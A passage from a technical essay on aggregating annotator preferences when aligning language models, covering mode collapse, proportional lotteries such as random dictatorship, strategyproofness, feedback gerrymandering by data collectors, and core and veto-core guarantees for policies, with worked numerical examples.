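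Researchers disagree about why trained models lose variety. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes this to the form of KL divergence that standard training implicitly minimises, which favours concentrating on one region of high reward. It proposes matching a target distribution within each group of sampled responses instead. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the direction of the divergence matters less than the target distribution. Their diagnosis seems more useful for proportionality, since even perfect training with $\beta = 1{,}000$ would produce the last row of the table.

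*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes mode collapse to the objective, and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. Training then favours outcomes with a high ratio of reward to probability until the ratio is the same for every outcome, which makes probabilities proportional to rewards. Under this rule, rewards of 0.65, 0.175 and 0.175 would lead directly to the first-choice shares. Adding a KL penalty would put the policy somewhere between those shares and the base model.

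### Preference collapse and preference matching

A real base model is far from uniform. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, showed how this distorts the result even if the reward model is perfect. Suppose a share $p$ of annotators prefers the first of two responses, and the base model produces it with probability $b$. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy produces it with probability

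$$\frac{bp}{bp+(1-b)(1-p)}.$$

If 65 per cent of annotators prefer a response that the base model gives 10 per cent of the time, the trained model gives it only 17 per cent of the time. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the base model almost always gives one response, and the trained model almost never gives the other.

Xiao and colleagues found signs of this in two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For each prompt, they generated two responses. The base model usually gave one of the two nearly all of their combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect the base model's split is so uneven partly because the responses differ in length. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words and word fragments that the model generates one at a time. If each token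 has a probability of 0.8, a response that is 20 tokens longer is about 87 times less likely.

Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$. The average bonus is the policy's entropy, a measure of its variety, and the optimal policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(x,y')}}.$$

This is the policy that a uniform base and $\beta = 1$ would give. They also prove that essentially no other bonus works. Let $R(\pi)$ be a bonus that depends on a response's probability $\pi$. At the optimum, $r + R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi)$ must be the same for every response, while preference matching requires $r = \log\pi + \text{constant}$. Together these conditions give $(\pi R)' = -\log\pi + \text{constant}$, and integrating gives

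$$R(\pi) = -\log\pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The terms with $C_1$ and $C_2$ add the same amount to the objective for every policy, so they do not affect the optimum.

The pure version produced unreadable text with OPT-1.3B. Its perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is, was about 2,344, compared with 7 under standard RLHF. Almost all strings of tokens are meaningless, and a bonus for variety makes the model more likely to produce them. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the bonus only to responses to which the base model assigns enough probability, and keep a KL penalty for the rest. This reduced the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. With Llama-2-7B, the average response grew from 108 tokens to 254.

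The tests compare the policy with the reward model, not with annotators. In the 200-annotator example, a policy that perfectly matched the fitted reward model would still give 0.46, 0.39 and 0.15.

A single reward function with the right bonus can match a target, and later work asked whether a game between policies, as in Nash learning, could do the same. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that, without a penalty, no payoff that is a smooth function of pairwise preferences makes the matching policy the only solution in every case, even when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. A payoff that depends on the number of possible responses would work, but for a language model this number is enormous and unknown.

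### Near-duplicates change scores and probabilities

Preference matching removes the dependence on the base model, but it makes the policy depend on how many ways there are to phrase an answer. Suppose we add an exact copy of C, the refusal, to the 200-annotator example, and annotators split evenly between C and its copy. Refusals now make up half of the responses, above the 46 per cent at which B overtakes A, so a policy that maximises reward switches from A to B. With $\beta = 1$ and a uniform base, the probabilities change as follows:

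| Responses and fit | A | B | C and its copy together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three responses | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Copy added, standard fit | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Copy added, the two refusals weighted as one | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit, with a small penalty on large rewards, is not robust to near-duplicates. Their alternative weights each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data, and they prove that adding a close enough copy of a response then barely changes the rewards. In one example, the possible responses fill a unit square and the data contain three of its corners. Adding a near-copy of one corner leaves the original with a weight of 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395, while the weights of the other two corners change only slightly.

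They also tested both methods on descriptions of Paris. The model gpt-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward at first, but adding near-copies gave art the highest average. With the weighted fit, the averages stayed roughly the same. The experiment shows that near-copies can change the result, but Procaccia and colleagues do not claim to know how often this happens with real data. Halpern and colleagues add that the guarantee depends on how a developer measures similarity between responses. Near-copies can also affect maximal lotteries, however close the copies are, though exact copies do not.

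Even a perfect correction of the scores doesn't fix the problem in the last row of the table. The two refusals together have the same influence on the fit as one would, but they still get a combined probability of 0.26 because a uniform base counts each version separately. A KL penalty towards a real base model avoids this, but the result then depends on how often the base model refuses.

A developer could remove both effects by setting a target for each viewpoint and not for each text. If every response expressing viewpoint $V$ gets the reward

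$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(V)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(V)},$$

the optimal policy gives $V$ its target probability however many paraphrases it has. The developer could estimate $\pi_{\text{base}}(V)$ by sampling from the base model, but would first have to decide which responses express the same viewpoint. If a survey of the arguments that leans slightly to one side counts as a survey, it competes with neutral surveys for the same 17.5 per cent.

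## Setting response probabilities in proportion to group size

The simplest proportional mixed policy gives each response a probability equal to the share of annotators who rank it first, which in the 200-annotator example is 0.65 for A and 0.175 each for B and C. Voting theorists call this rule random dictatorship, because it is equivalent to drawing one annotator at random for each answer and letting them choose. It is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, because an annotator's ballot matters only when they are drawn, and then they get the response they ranked first. In 1977 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that, with three or more responses and no restriction on preferences, it is the only kind of strategyproof rule that always follows a unanimous first choice.

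### First choices are missing from pairwise data

Pairwise shares are the same in a population split evenly between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A as in one split evenly between B, A, C and C, A, B. This is why a method that uses only pairwise shares cannot guarantee a response in the veto core. Pairwise shares also do not determine first choices. Half of the first population ranks A first, but nobody in the second does, so random dictatorship would give A a probability of 0.5 in the first and 0 in the second. Kim and colleagues use a similar pair of populations to prove that no pairwise method can implement random dictatorship.

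Collecting more comparisons would not help, since the shares in the example are already exact. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that anonymous two-way choices cannot separate lasting differences between types of people from the answers of people who had no clear preference but had to choose, however good the estimator. The same ambiguity affects attempts to recover groups as separate reward functions, including pairwise calibration, which requires a set of reward functions to reproduce the pairwise shares.

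The missing information is often easy to keep. Developers who have annotators rank four to nine responses already know each person's favourite among them, and lose that information only when they split the rankings into anonymous pairs.

With two responses, the share of annotators who prefer one to the other is also the share who rank it first, so pooled pairwise labels determine the proportional lottery. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study annotators whose utilities are linear in fixed features and a model that always chooses between two options. They prove that ordinary training on pooled labels gives every annotator the same expected utility as a protocol that picks a random annotator for each query and follows their choice. This protocol is random dictatorship if annotators always pick the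 option they prefer and each has the same weight on every query. The match also requires training queries to resemble those in deployment, and it holds on average over queries, not on each one. A single set of parameters can reproduce this lottery or approximate it arbitrarily closely. With three or more responses, pooled pairwise labels no longer determine the lottery.

### Two axioms for proportional policies

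Since exact proportionality is out of reach, Kim and colleagues, in work presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, define an approximate version. Let $w_i$ be the share of annotators who rank response $y_i$ first. A rule satisfies population-proportional alignment at level $\alpha$ if, for every response that someone ranks first,

$$\frac{\pi(y_i)}{w_i} \ge \alpha.$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the probability of each group's favourite response is at least half the group's share of annotators. At $\alpha = 1$, each response's probability must equal the share of annotators who rank it first, because the probabilities and the shares both sum to one. Reward maximisation and Nash learning both have $\alpha = 0$ in the 200-annotator example, because they never produce B or C.

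The second axiom, population-bounded manipulability, limits what a group can gain by lying. Suppose the annotators who rank $y_i$ first misreport the rest of their preferences in any way they like, while everyone else is honest. The resulting policy $\pi'$ must satisfy

$$\pi'(y_i) \le \gamma_1 w_i + \gamma_2, \qquad \gamma_1 > 0,\quad \gamma_1+\gamma_2 = 1.$$

Only a group that includes everyone can then be certain of getting its favourite. Random dictatorship meets this condition with $\gamma_1 = 1$, so a group gains nothing by lying.

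The Borda rule fails it. In an example by Kim and colleagues, 30 per cent of annotators rank three responses $y_1, y_2, y_3$, 45 per cent rank them $y_2, y_1, y_3$, and 25 per cent rank them $y_3, y_1, y_2$. The Borda winner is $y_1$, but if the 45 per cent falsely rank $y_1$ last, $y_2$ wins and they get their favourite every time.

Nash learning can be even easier to exploit. Suppose there are three groups of almost equal size, each with its own favourite response and evenly split on the other two. If the first group has 34.3 per cent of annotators, the second 32.3 and the third 33.3, the Nash solution always picks the first group's favourite. But if everyone in the third group claims to prefer the second group's favourite to the first group's, this creates a majority cycle, and the Nash solution gives the third group's favourite a probability of 0.94.

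### A policy built from each response's worst contest

Pairwise shares do not reveal the size of a group, but they do limit it. Everyone who ranks $y_i$ first prefers it to every other response, so the group cannot be larger than the response's lowest win rate,

$$u_i = \min_{y \ne y_i} P(y_i \succ y).$$

Kim and colleagues give each response a probability in proportion to this upper limit:

$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

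In the 200-annotator example, A gets 65 per cent against both B and C. B's lowest share is 35 per cent, against A, and C's is 17.5 per cent, against B. Dividing each of these limits by their sum, 1.175, gives the policy. The last row of the table is for the other set of 200 annotators, which has the same pairwise shares. In that set, 95 annotators rank A first, 70 rank B first and 35 rank C first.

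| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest win rate | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| Policy | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| First-choice share, original population | 0.65 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| First-choice share, other population | 0.475 | 0.35 | 0.175 |

Because $w_i \le u_i$, every group gets at least a fraction $1/\sum_j u_j \approx 0.85$ of its share. No policy can guarantee a larger fraction on these data. Giving every group a fraction $\alpha$ of its share in both populations requires probabilities of at least $0.65\alpha$, $0.35\alpha$ and $0.175\alpha$, which sum to more than 1 when $\alpha$ is above about 0.85. By comparison, the Bradley-Terry fit with $\beta = 1$ and a uniform base model gives A's supporters 0.71 of their share in the original population.

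The sum of the $u_i$ depends only on the comparisons, so a developer can calculate the guarantee for each prompt without knowing who the groups are. The guarantee is exact when all but two responses lose unanimously to some other response, and it gets weaker as the number of remaining contenders grows. Kim and colleagues prove that, with $M$ responses, no pairwise method can guarantee every group more than a fraction $2/M$ of its share. Suppose annotators split evenly on every pair. Any policy gives some response a probability of at most $1/M$. The data are consistent with a population in which half the annotators rank that response first and the other half rank it last, with the two halves ordering everything else in opposite ways. The half that ranks it first then gets at most $1/M$, which is $2/M$ of its share of one half.

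The paper's rule always reaches this limit. For any two responses, $u_i + u_j \le P(y_i \succ y_j) + P(y_j \succ y_i) = 1$, so the average $u_i$ is at most one half, the sum is at most $M/2$, and the guarantee is at least $2/M$. No pairwise method does better in the worst case. But with 20 responses, a group may get only a tenth of its share in the worst case, and a language model can write far more than 20 responses, which lowers the guarantee further.

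Paraphrases make this a practical problem. Suppose the 200-annotator example contained ten versions of the refusal, C, and annotators split evenly between any two of them. Each version would still have a lowest win rate of 0.175. Together they would get 64 per cent of the probability, although only 17.5 per cent of annotators rank a refusal first. A's probability would fall to 24 per cent. Random dictatorship avoids this because the ten versions would divide the 17.5 per cent between them. A developer who uses the pairwise rule would first have to group responses by viewpoint.

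### Trading proportionality against majority rule

Condorcet consistency requires a policy to choose the Condorcet winner with certainty whenever there is one. This rules out any positive level of proportionality. If 51 per cent of annotators prefer one of two responses, a Condorcet-consistent policy always gives that response, and the other 49 per cent never get the one they prefer.

Kim and colleagues offer a compromise with an adjustable parameter, written here as $\lambda$:

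$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i e^{\lambda u_i}}{\sum_j u_j e^{\lambda u_j}}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is the proportional rule. As $\lambda$ grows, the probability concentrates on the response with the highest $u_i$. A Condorcet winner always has the highest $u_i$, because it gets more than half the votes in every pairwise contest and every rival gets less than half against it. In the 200-annotator example, $\lambda = 5$ gives probabilities of 0.873 for A, 0.105 for B and 0.022 for C, so the minorities soon lose most of their share.

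Even at $\lambda = 0$, the policy can favour a response with few supporters. Suppose 30 per cent of annotators rank three responses in the order $y_1, y_2, y_3$, 10 per cent rank them $y_2, y_3, y_1$, 30 per cent $y_3, y_1, y_2$ and 30 per cent $y_3, y_2, y_1$. The rule gives $y_2$ a probability of 0.31 and $y_1$ only 0.23, although three times as many annotators rank $y_1$ first and 60 per cent prefer it to $y_2$. The axiom allows this because it only sets a minimum for each group.

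### Tests on films and language models

Kim and colleagues tested the rule on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people from MovieLens, a film-rating dataset. In each of 50 runs, they drew 100,000 pairwise comparisons and trained each method on them. They measured the proportionality level $\alpha$ and how often people would prefer the policy's film to one chosen uniformly at random.

| Method | Win rate against a random film | Proportionality level |
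|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional rule, λ = 0 | 59.9% | 0.49 |

The average $u_i$ was about 0.19, which implies a guarantee of roughly 0.26, and the worst-served group did better than this. However, proportionality greatly reduced popularity, and the proportional rule's win rate was only about ten points above that of a random choice. Raising $\lambda$ gradually moved the results towards those of reward maximisation.

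A language model cannot compare each response with every possible rival, so Kim and colleagues train a second predictor, the selector, to find the rival that people most often prefer to a given response to a prompt. They use the response's estimated win rate against this rival in place of $u_i$, then train the policy towards the resulting probabilities with the usual KL penalty.

They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in this way. One test had ten questions about favourite colours, ten possible answers and 1,000 simulated annotators. The other two tests used 52,000 prompts from the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset and two simulated groups, one with 80 per cent of the annotators and the other with 20 per cent. In one of these tests, one group wanted answers for a schoolchild and the other wanted answers for a PhD student. In the other test, one group wanted a friendly style and the other an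 unfriendly one. GPT-4.1 wrote the answers for each group and later classified the trained model's answers. The baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Win rates are against the original model.

| Test | Proportionality, λ = 0 | Proportionality, λ = 1 | Proportionality, DPO | Win rate, λ = 0 | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
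| Colours | 0.088 | 0.0003 | 0.000 | 62% | 86% |
| Expertise | 0.143 | 0.127 | 0.132 | 76% | 77% |
| Style | 0.501 | 0.364 | 0.379 | 84% | 85% |

On real prompts, the proportional rule improved on DPO slightly for expertise and more for style, but at $\lambda = 1$ it did slightly worse than DPO on both. If the shortfall fell on the smaller group, as the high win rates suggest, that group made up 20 per cent of annotators but got the kind of answer it preferred only about 3 per cent of the time for expertise and 10 per cent for style.

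These figures are also well below the exact rule's guarantees of at least 0.2 with ten colours and 1 with two kinds of answer, so the trained models evidently did not follow the rule closely. The KL penalty and errors in estimating $u_i$ may both have contributed. Kim and colleagues attribute the weak effect of $\lambda$ on the Alpaca prompts to noise in GPT-4.1's classifications, and describe the results as initial evidence that the method scales.

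### What a group can gain by lying

The proportional rule is not strategyproof, but Kim and colleagues bound the damage. A group's best strategy always keeps its true favourite first, since this can only raise the favourite's $u_i$. What it can do is lower the $u_j$ of other responses by misreporting its lower preferences. It cannot push any of them below the true $w_j$, because the annotators who rank $y_j$ first still report honestly. The others therefore keep a total of at least $1 - w_i$, and

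$$\pi'(y_i) \le \frac{u_i}{u_i + 1 - w_i} \le \frac{1 + w_i}{2}.$$

The last expression is loose for small groups, since it would allow a group of 10 per cent to reach 55 per cent. The middle one is often much tighter. In the 200-annotator example, it is 0.298 for the annotators who rank B first. B already gets that probability, so they have nothing to gain. The 35 who rank C first can raise C from 0.149 to 0.175 by claiming to prefer A to B. This also lowers B, their second choice, from 0.298 to 0.175 and raises A, which they like least, from 0.553 to 0.65. They benefit overall only if they value B less than about a fifth as much as C, with A valued at zero. The move still counts as a gain under the axiom, because only the group's favourite matters there.

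In the film experiment, a lying group raised its favourite's probability by 6.1 percentage points on average under reward maximisation and 1.2 points under Nash learning. With $\lambda = 1$, the gain was below 0.1 points.

Other work tries to remove the incentive to misreport preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that a single dishonest annotator can ruin a method that maximises average utility. If the annotator claims to care enormously about a feature that matters to nobody, the policy pursues that feature at everyone else's expense. They also prove that, with $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best achievable average utility. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule. Classical theorems imply that a strategyproof voting rule either follows one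 fixed voter or chooses between two fixed alternatives, and both kinds of rule do badly for some preferences.

Their own method leaves annotators a small incentive to lie. It fits separate reward weights for each annotator, takes the median of each weight across annotators, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data. Exaggeration does not move a median, because someone already above it has the same effect however far above it they claim to be. The possible gain from lying shrinks as the data on each annotator grow, provided the policy can adjust each feature independently. But a median follows the majority, so if 65 per cent of annotators want more of a feature and 35 per cent want less, the median is that of someone who wants more, and the minority has no influence on it.

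Majority rule and random dictatorship can both be strategyproof, at least for two-way decisions. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under their linear model, a rule is strategyproof if it settles each query by a vote in which extra support for an option never makes that option less likely to win. Both rules meet this condition, so a developer who wants honest reports would need some other reason to prefer one.

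*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) describes a different mechanism, which directly rewards truthful workers with higher payment or more long-term influence. Giving them more influence seems hard to reconcile with proportionality, since a group's weight would then depend on more than its size.

### Steering the result with honest feedback

These results all concern annotators who lie, but the person who assigns the comparisons can also change the outcome. The learned reward depends on which responses developers compare, and *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) shows that it can also depend on which annotators judge which comparisons, even if they are all honest and do the same amount of work.

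Suppose one annotator tends to label health answers as unsafe and another tends to label political answers as unsafe. A collector who knows this from their past judgments can get two "unsafe" labels by giving the first annotator the health answer and the second the political one. Swapping the answers would probably produce none. In both cases, each person judges one answer and each answer gets one judgment, so an audit that only counts participation would not detect the problem.

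Liu and colleagues simulated this with existing datasets in which each person had judged many items. The collector used past judgments to predict how each person would judge each new item, then assigned people to items to make the predicted total as high or as low as possible. Each person's workload and the number of judges per item stayed fixed, as did the demographic mix of judges where the design specified one. A model then learned from the honest judgments of the people chosen.

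On DICES, a dataset of safety judgments about chatbot conversations, 104 people each judged three of 104 training items. Compared with assignments that ignored past judgments, steering raised the share of new responses that the trained model flagged as unsafe by 63 percentage points in one split of the data and by 5 in another. In two designs with a larger version of the dataset, the increases were 9 and 6 points, though the 6-point increase was not clearly different from zero. On a dataset of hazard ratings for road videos, steering moved the average score by about 3.5 points out of 100 in either direction. The effect disappeared when Liu and colleagues shuffled each person's past judgments among the items they had judged, so the collector was exploiting differences in how people judge particular kinds of content.

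They also prove that the possible distortion is large. In their smallest case, 27 people rank three responses, and on each pair 15 of the 27 agree with the order A, B, C. Each person answers only one comparison, and each pair gets nine answers. By choosing who compares which pair, a collector who knows the rankings can make the vote on each pair either 7 to 2 for this order or 6 to 3 against it. Honest answers could thus show a complete reversal of the majority's ranking, or a cycle. This requires close contests, because a majority with a wide enough margin wins under any assignment.

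One remedy is to make half the assignments by a public rule that doesn't depend on past judgments and let the collector make the rest. On the road videos, this reduced the gap between a model steered up and a model steered down from 7.0 to 2.8 points without any more judgments. Requiring each person to judge a set number of items from each content group helped on the videos but had no clear benefit on the chatbot data.

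The experiments used ratings of single items, but a rule based on $u_i$ seems just as vulnerable, since anyone who can shift the recorded pairwise shares can shift every $u_i$. Population-bounded manipulability does not prevent this, because it limits only the gains from misreporting, and nobody is misreporting here. Random dictatorship would avoid the problem if every annotator named a favourite for every prompt, but that would be expensive. Drawing the annotators for each prompt at random is cheaper and keeps the shares correct on average.

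### One side's answer for each user

A lottery can be fair on average, but each user still gets a single answer, which may be the one they like least. Suppose users' preferences are distributed in the same way as those of the 200 annotators. Under random dictatorship, a user gets their favourite answer about 48 per cent of the time, since a user and an independently drawn annotator have the same favourite with probability $0.65^2 + 0.175^2 + 0.175^2$. If the model always answered A, 65 per cent of users would get their favourite. The lottery gives each minority's favourite answer in proportion to the minority's size, but many of those answers go to users who prefer a different one.

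With proportional probabilities, minorities no longer lose every time. Someone who ranks B first gets B in 17.5 per cent of answers instead of none. This helps people who ask many similar questions, and it suits preferences like the one about emojis, where a bad draw does little harm. It helps much less when someone asks once about a disputed law, reads one side's case and doesn't know that a lottery chose it. For such questions, the objection seems to deserve a better reply than an appeal to averages.

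One reply is to give different users different policies. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) compares policies that depend on a user's group with a single Nash-style lottery for everyone. It measures each group's welfare against that of the best single lottery for that group. The group-dependent policy did best against this benchmark in every group selected for the test. But the developer has to know which groups a user belongs to, and the annotators no longer share one policy.

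Lotteries can also do badly on total welfare. If 99 annotators slightly prefer a response that would badly harm the hundredth, random dictatorship gives that response 99 per cent of the time. Majority rule would do no better in this example. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the welfare loss in such cases has no upper limit. But in four datasets of human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems, they found that random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best achievable welfare.

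They also propose maximising total welfare subject to a minimum level for each annotator. In their data on chatbot responses, from 2,387 annotators, welfare maximisation, ordinary RLHF and random dictatorship each left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random. Setting the minimum at the random-choice level prevents this but lowers average welfare, and the developer must estimate how strongly each annotator feels.

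Another weakness of population-proportional alignment, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge, is that it counts only first choices. Suppose four annotators each have a different favourite, all rank x second, and value their favourite at 1, x at 0.9 and everything else at 0. Random dictatorship never gives x, so each annotator's expected utility is 0.25. Under the pairwise rule, x has a $u_i$ of 0.75 because it beats each favourite by three votes to one, and it gets a probability of 0.43. This happens to raise each annotator's expected utility to 0.53, although the rule scores lower than random dictatorship on the axiom. Always giving x would raise it further, to 0.9, and would also maximise Nash welfare, the product of the annotators' utilities.

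## Core and veto guarantees for whole policies

In the example with four annotators, random dictatorship never selects x, their shared second choice, although all four would be better off with it. The core, applied to lotteries instead of committees, can detect this because it compares whole policies by what annotators get from them.

### The core for lotteries

Let $u_i(\pi)$ be annotator $i$'s expected utility under policy $\pi$, which is the average of their utilities for the responses, weighted by the policy's probabilities. A group $S$ blocks $\pi$ if there is another policy $q$ with

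$$\frac{|S|}{n}\,u_i(q) \ge u_i(\pi) \quad\text{for every } i \in S,$$

and the inequality is strict for at least one member. A policy is in the core if no group blocks it. The group controls only its share of the probability, $|S|/n$, and the test treats the rest as worth nothing to it. For a single annotator, the core guarantees at least $1/n$ of the utility of their favourite response. For the whole population, it means that no other policy makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Random dictatorship fails in the example because all four annotators together can block it with x.

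A policy that maximises Nash welfare is always in the core. Let $\pi^*$ maximise $\sum_i \log u_i(\pi)$, and let $q$ be any other policy. Moving a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability from $\pi^*$ to $q$ changes annotator $i$'s utility to $(1-\varepsilon)u_i(\pi^*) + \varepsilon u_i(q)$. At $\varepsilon = 0$, the derivative of the sum of logarithms is

$$\sum_i \frac{u_i(q)}{u_i(\pi^*)} - n.$$

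This cannot be positive, because a small move towards $q$ would then raise Nash welfare. The utility ratios therefore sum to at most $n$. If a group $S$ could block $\pi^*$ with $q$, each member's ratio would be at least $n/|S|$ and at least one would be higher, so the members' ratios would sum to more than $n$. No ratio is negative, so the total would also exceed $n$, a contradiction.

*Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability* (Chaudhury, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied this argument to federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without sharing their raw data. The proof covers any utilities that are concave in the model's parameters. Neural networks do not meet this condition, and the guarantee for them covers only small changes to the parameters. Even so, in one image-recognition test with three participants, maximising Nash welfare instead of using ordinary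 averaging raised the lowest utility from 0.25 to 1.63, while the other two fell from 3.25 to 3.17 and from 3.46 to 3.32.

### Known utilities and an agreed zero

The proof needs utilities that are known and non-negative. Multiplying one annotator's utilities by a constant changes nothing, because the ratios stay the same, but other changes can matter a great deal. In the 200-annotator example, suppose everyone values their first choice at 1 and their last at 0. The policy that maximises Nash welfare then depends on what they think of their second choice:

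| Value of the second choice | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.65 or more | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The policy in the first row is the same as random dictatorship, and the policy in the last row always picks B, the only response in the veto core. All three rows are consistent with the same rankings, so a developer cannot determine which policy to train even from complete rankings.

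The zero point of the utilities also matters. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators value response $y_1$ at 1 and $y_2$ at 0, and the other 40 have the opposite utilities. If $p$ is the probability of $y_1$, maximizing Nash welfare means maximizing $0.6\log p + 0.4\log(1-p)$, which gives $p = 0.6$. This is also the only policy in the core, since the 60 could secure an expected utility of 0.6 with their share of the probability and the 40 could secure 0.4 with theirs.

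If we add 1 to every utility, so that everyone values the answer they dislike at 1 and the one they prefer at 2, the optimum rises to $p = 0.8$. Adding 2 instead raises it to 1, and the minority gets nothing it wants, even though nobody's preferences between policies have changed. The 2022 federated method defines utility as a constant slightly above the highest possible loss, minus the actual loss, so the worst possible model has a utility close to zero. For a language model, the worst possible response is probably gibberish. Compared with gibberish, both sides' answers to a political question may look almost equally good, and then the core guarantees a minority very little. To protect minorities, developers would need to set zero closer to the answer that each side rejects, but they can't determine that point from annotators' comparisons, which reveal only differences in utility.

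### The supporting reward is a tie

A single reward function can support the Nash policy, but only in a weak sense. Define

$$r(y) = \sum_i \frac{u_i(y)}{u_i(\pi^*)}.$$

This is a weighted sum of the annotators' utilities, with more weight for annotators who get less from $\pi^*$. The condition on utility ratios, applied to the policy that always answers $y$, implies that $r(y) \le n$ for every response $y$. The average of $r$ under $\pi^*$ is $n$, so every response that $\pi^*$ uses has reward $n$. The Nash policy therefore maximises this reward, but so does any policy that uses only those responses.

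In the 60/40 case, the reward function gives $y_1$ a score of $60 \times 1/0.6 = 100$ and $y_2$ a score of $40 \times 1/0.4 = 100$. The proportions therefore depend entirely on how training breaks the tie. A tiny error in either score would lead training to give one response all the probability. With the usual KL penalty, equal rewards would leave the base model's proportions unchanged, so a base model that answers $y_1$ 90 per cent of the time would continue to do so.

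Training can still reach 0.6 if the reward changes during training. The federated method divides each participant's gradient by that participant's current utility. If the policy starts at $p = 0.5$, this is equivalent to a reward of 120 for $y_1$ and 80 for $y_2$, so training raises $p$ until the two rewards are equal at $p = 0.6$. If a developer saved only the final reward function and trained a new model on it, the new model would not reproduce these proportions. A reward based on the logarithm of the ratio of target to base probabilities would preserve them for one penalty strength, but the developer would have to compute the target first.

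### Ranking policies by volume

A veto does not require utilities. Chaudhury, Murhekar and colleagues (2024) turned to vetoes in *Fair Federated Learning via the Proportional Veto Core* because the utility-based core can fail when utilities are not concave. In their example, the possible models lie on a line from 0 to 1. One participant gets a utility of 1 from the model at 0, the other gets the same from the model at 1, and each utility falls to zero within a short distance. Every model therefore gives at least one participant zero utility. A lottery between the two end models would give each participant half of their maximum utility in expectation, but a federation that deploys one model cannot use it.

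A model's rank for a participant is the share of all possible models that the participant likes no better than it. A group can block a model if its members all prefer a large enough share of the other models to it. The core, which is the set of models that no group can block, contains at least one model under almost any utilities. The proof adapts Moulin's procedure, in which participants take turns rejecting options.

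Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, carried this construction over to policies. They consider a system that moves between states and takes an action in each, while every person has their own reward for each combination of state and action. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure $d(s,a)$, the fraction of the time that it spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. A person's expected return is then the weighted sum

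$$\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,R_i(s,a),$$

and dividing $d(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ recovers the policy. The possible occupancy measures are the ones that satisfy a few linear conditions: no entry is negative, the entries sum to 1, and the system enters each state as often as it leaves. Together they form a polytope, a solid with flat faces in many dimensions. For a single prompt, the polytope is just the set of probability distributions over responses, which is a line segment for two responses and a triangle for three.

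A policy's rank for a person is the fraction of the polytope's volume made up of policies they like no better than that one. Rescaling a person's rewards or adding a constant to them leaves this rank unchanged, so people's rewards don't need a common scale or zero point. A group $S$ blocks a policy if all its members prefer every policy in some set to that policy, and the set fills at least $1 - |S|/n + \varepsilon$ of the polytope's volume, where $\varepsilon$ is again a small tolerance. Chooi and colleagues use much the same condition for statements, with probability in place of volume.

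To find a policy that no group blocks, the algorithm goes through the people one at a time. For each person, it removes the remaining policies whose return for that person is below a minimum. It sets this minimum by binary search so that the removed policies make up just under $1/n$ of the original volume. It then picks the policy with the highest total return from those left. Exact volumes are hard to compute in many dimensions, but randomised methods can approximate them in polynomial time.

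In the 60/40 case, the polytope is the line of possible values of $p$. The majority blocks any $p$ up to $0.6 - \varepsilon$, because the policies above it take up at least $0.4 + \varepsilon$ of the line. The minority blocks any $p$ from $0.6 + \varepsilon$ upwards. The core is therefore a narrow band around 0.6. The veto core over the two responses always selects the majority's preferred response, whereas the veto core over policies lets the minority reject the two fifths of the line that it likes least.

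### An equal rank for everyone

The veto core gives little protection to someone who disagrees with everybody else. With 100 people, it guarantees that person a policy they like at least as well as about 1 per cent of the alternatives. Alamdari and colleagues also study $q$-quantile fairness, which requires that every person like the chosen policy at least as well as a share $q$ of all policies.

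They prove that some policy always achieves $q = 1/e$, or about 37 per cent, however many people there are. The proof uses the polytope's centroid, its average point. Branko Grünbaum published a proof in 1960 that any flat cut through the centroid of a convex solid leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume on each side. Each person's reward defines one such cut, so everyone likes the centroid at least as well as $1/e$ of the policies. For a single prompt, the centroid gives every response the same probability, so a model can meet the guarantee without using anyone's preferences.

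With $\ell$ responses to one prompt, the exact bound is

$$\Big(\frac{\ell-1}{\ell}\Big)^{\ell-1},$$

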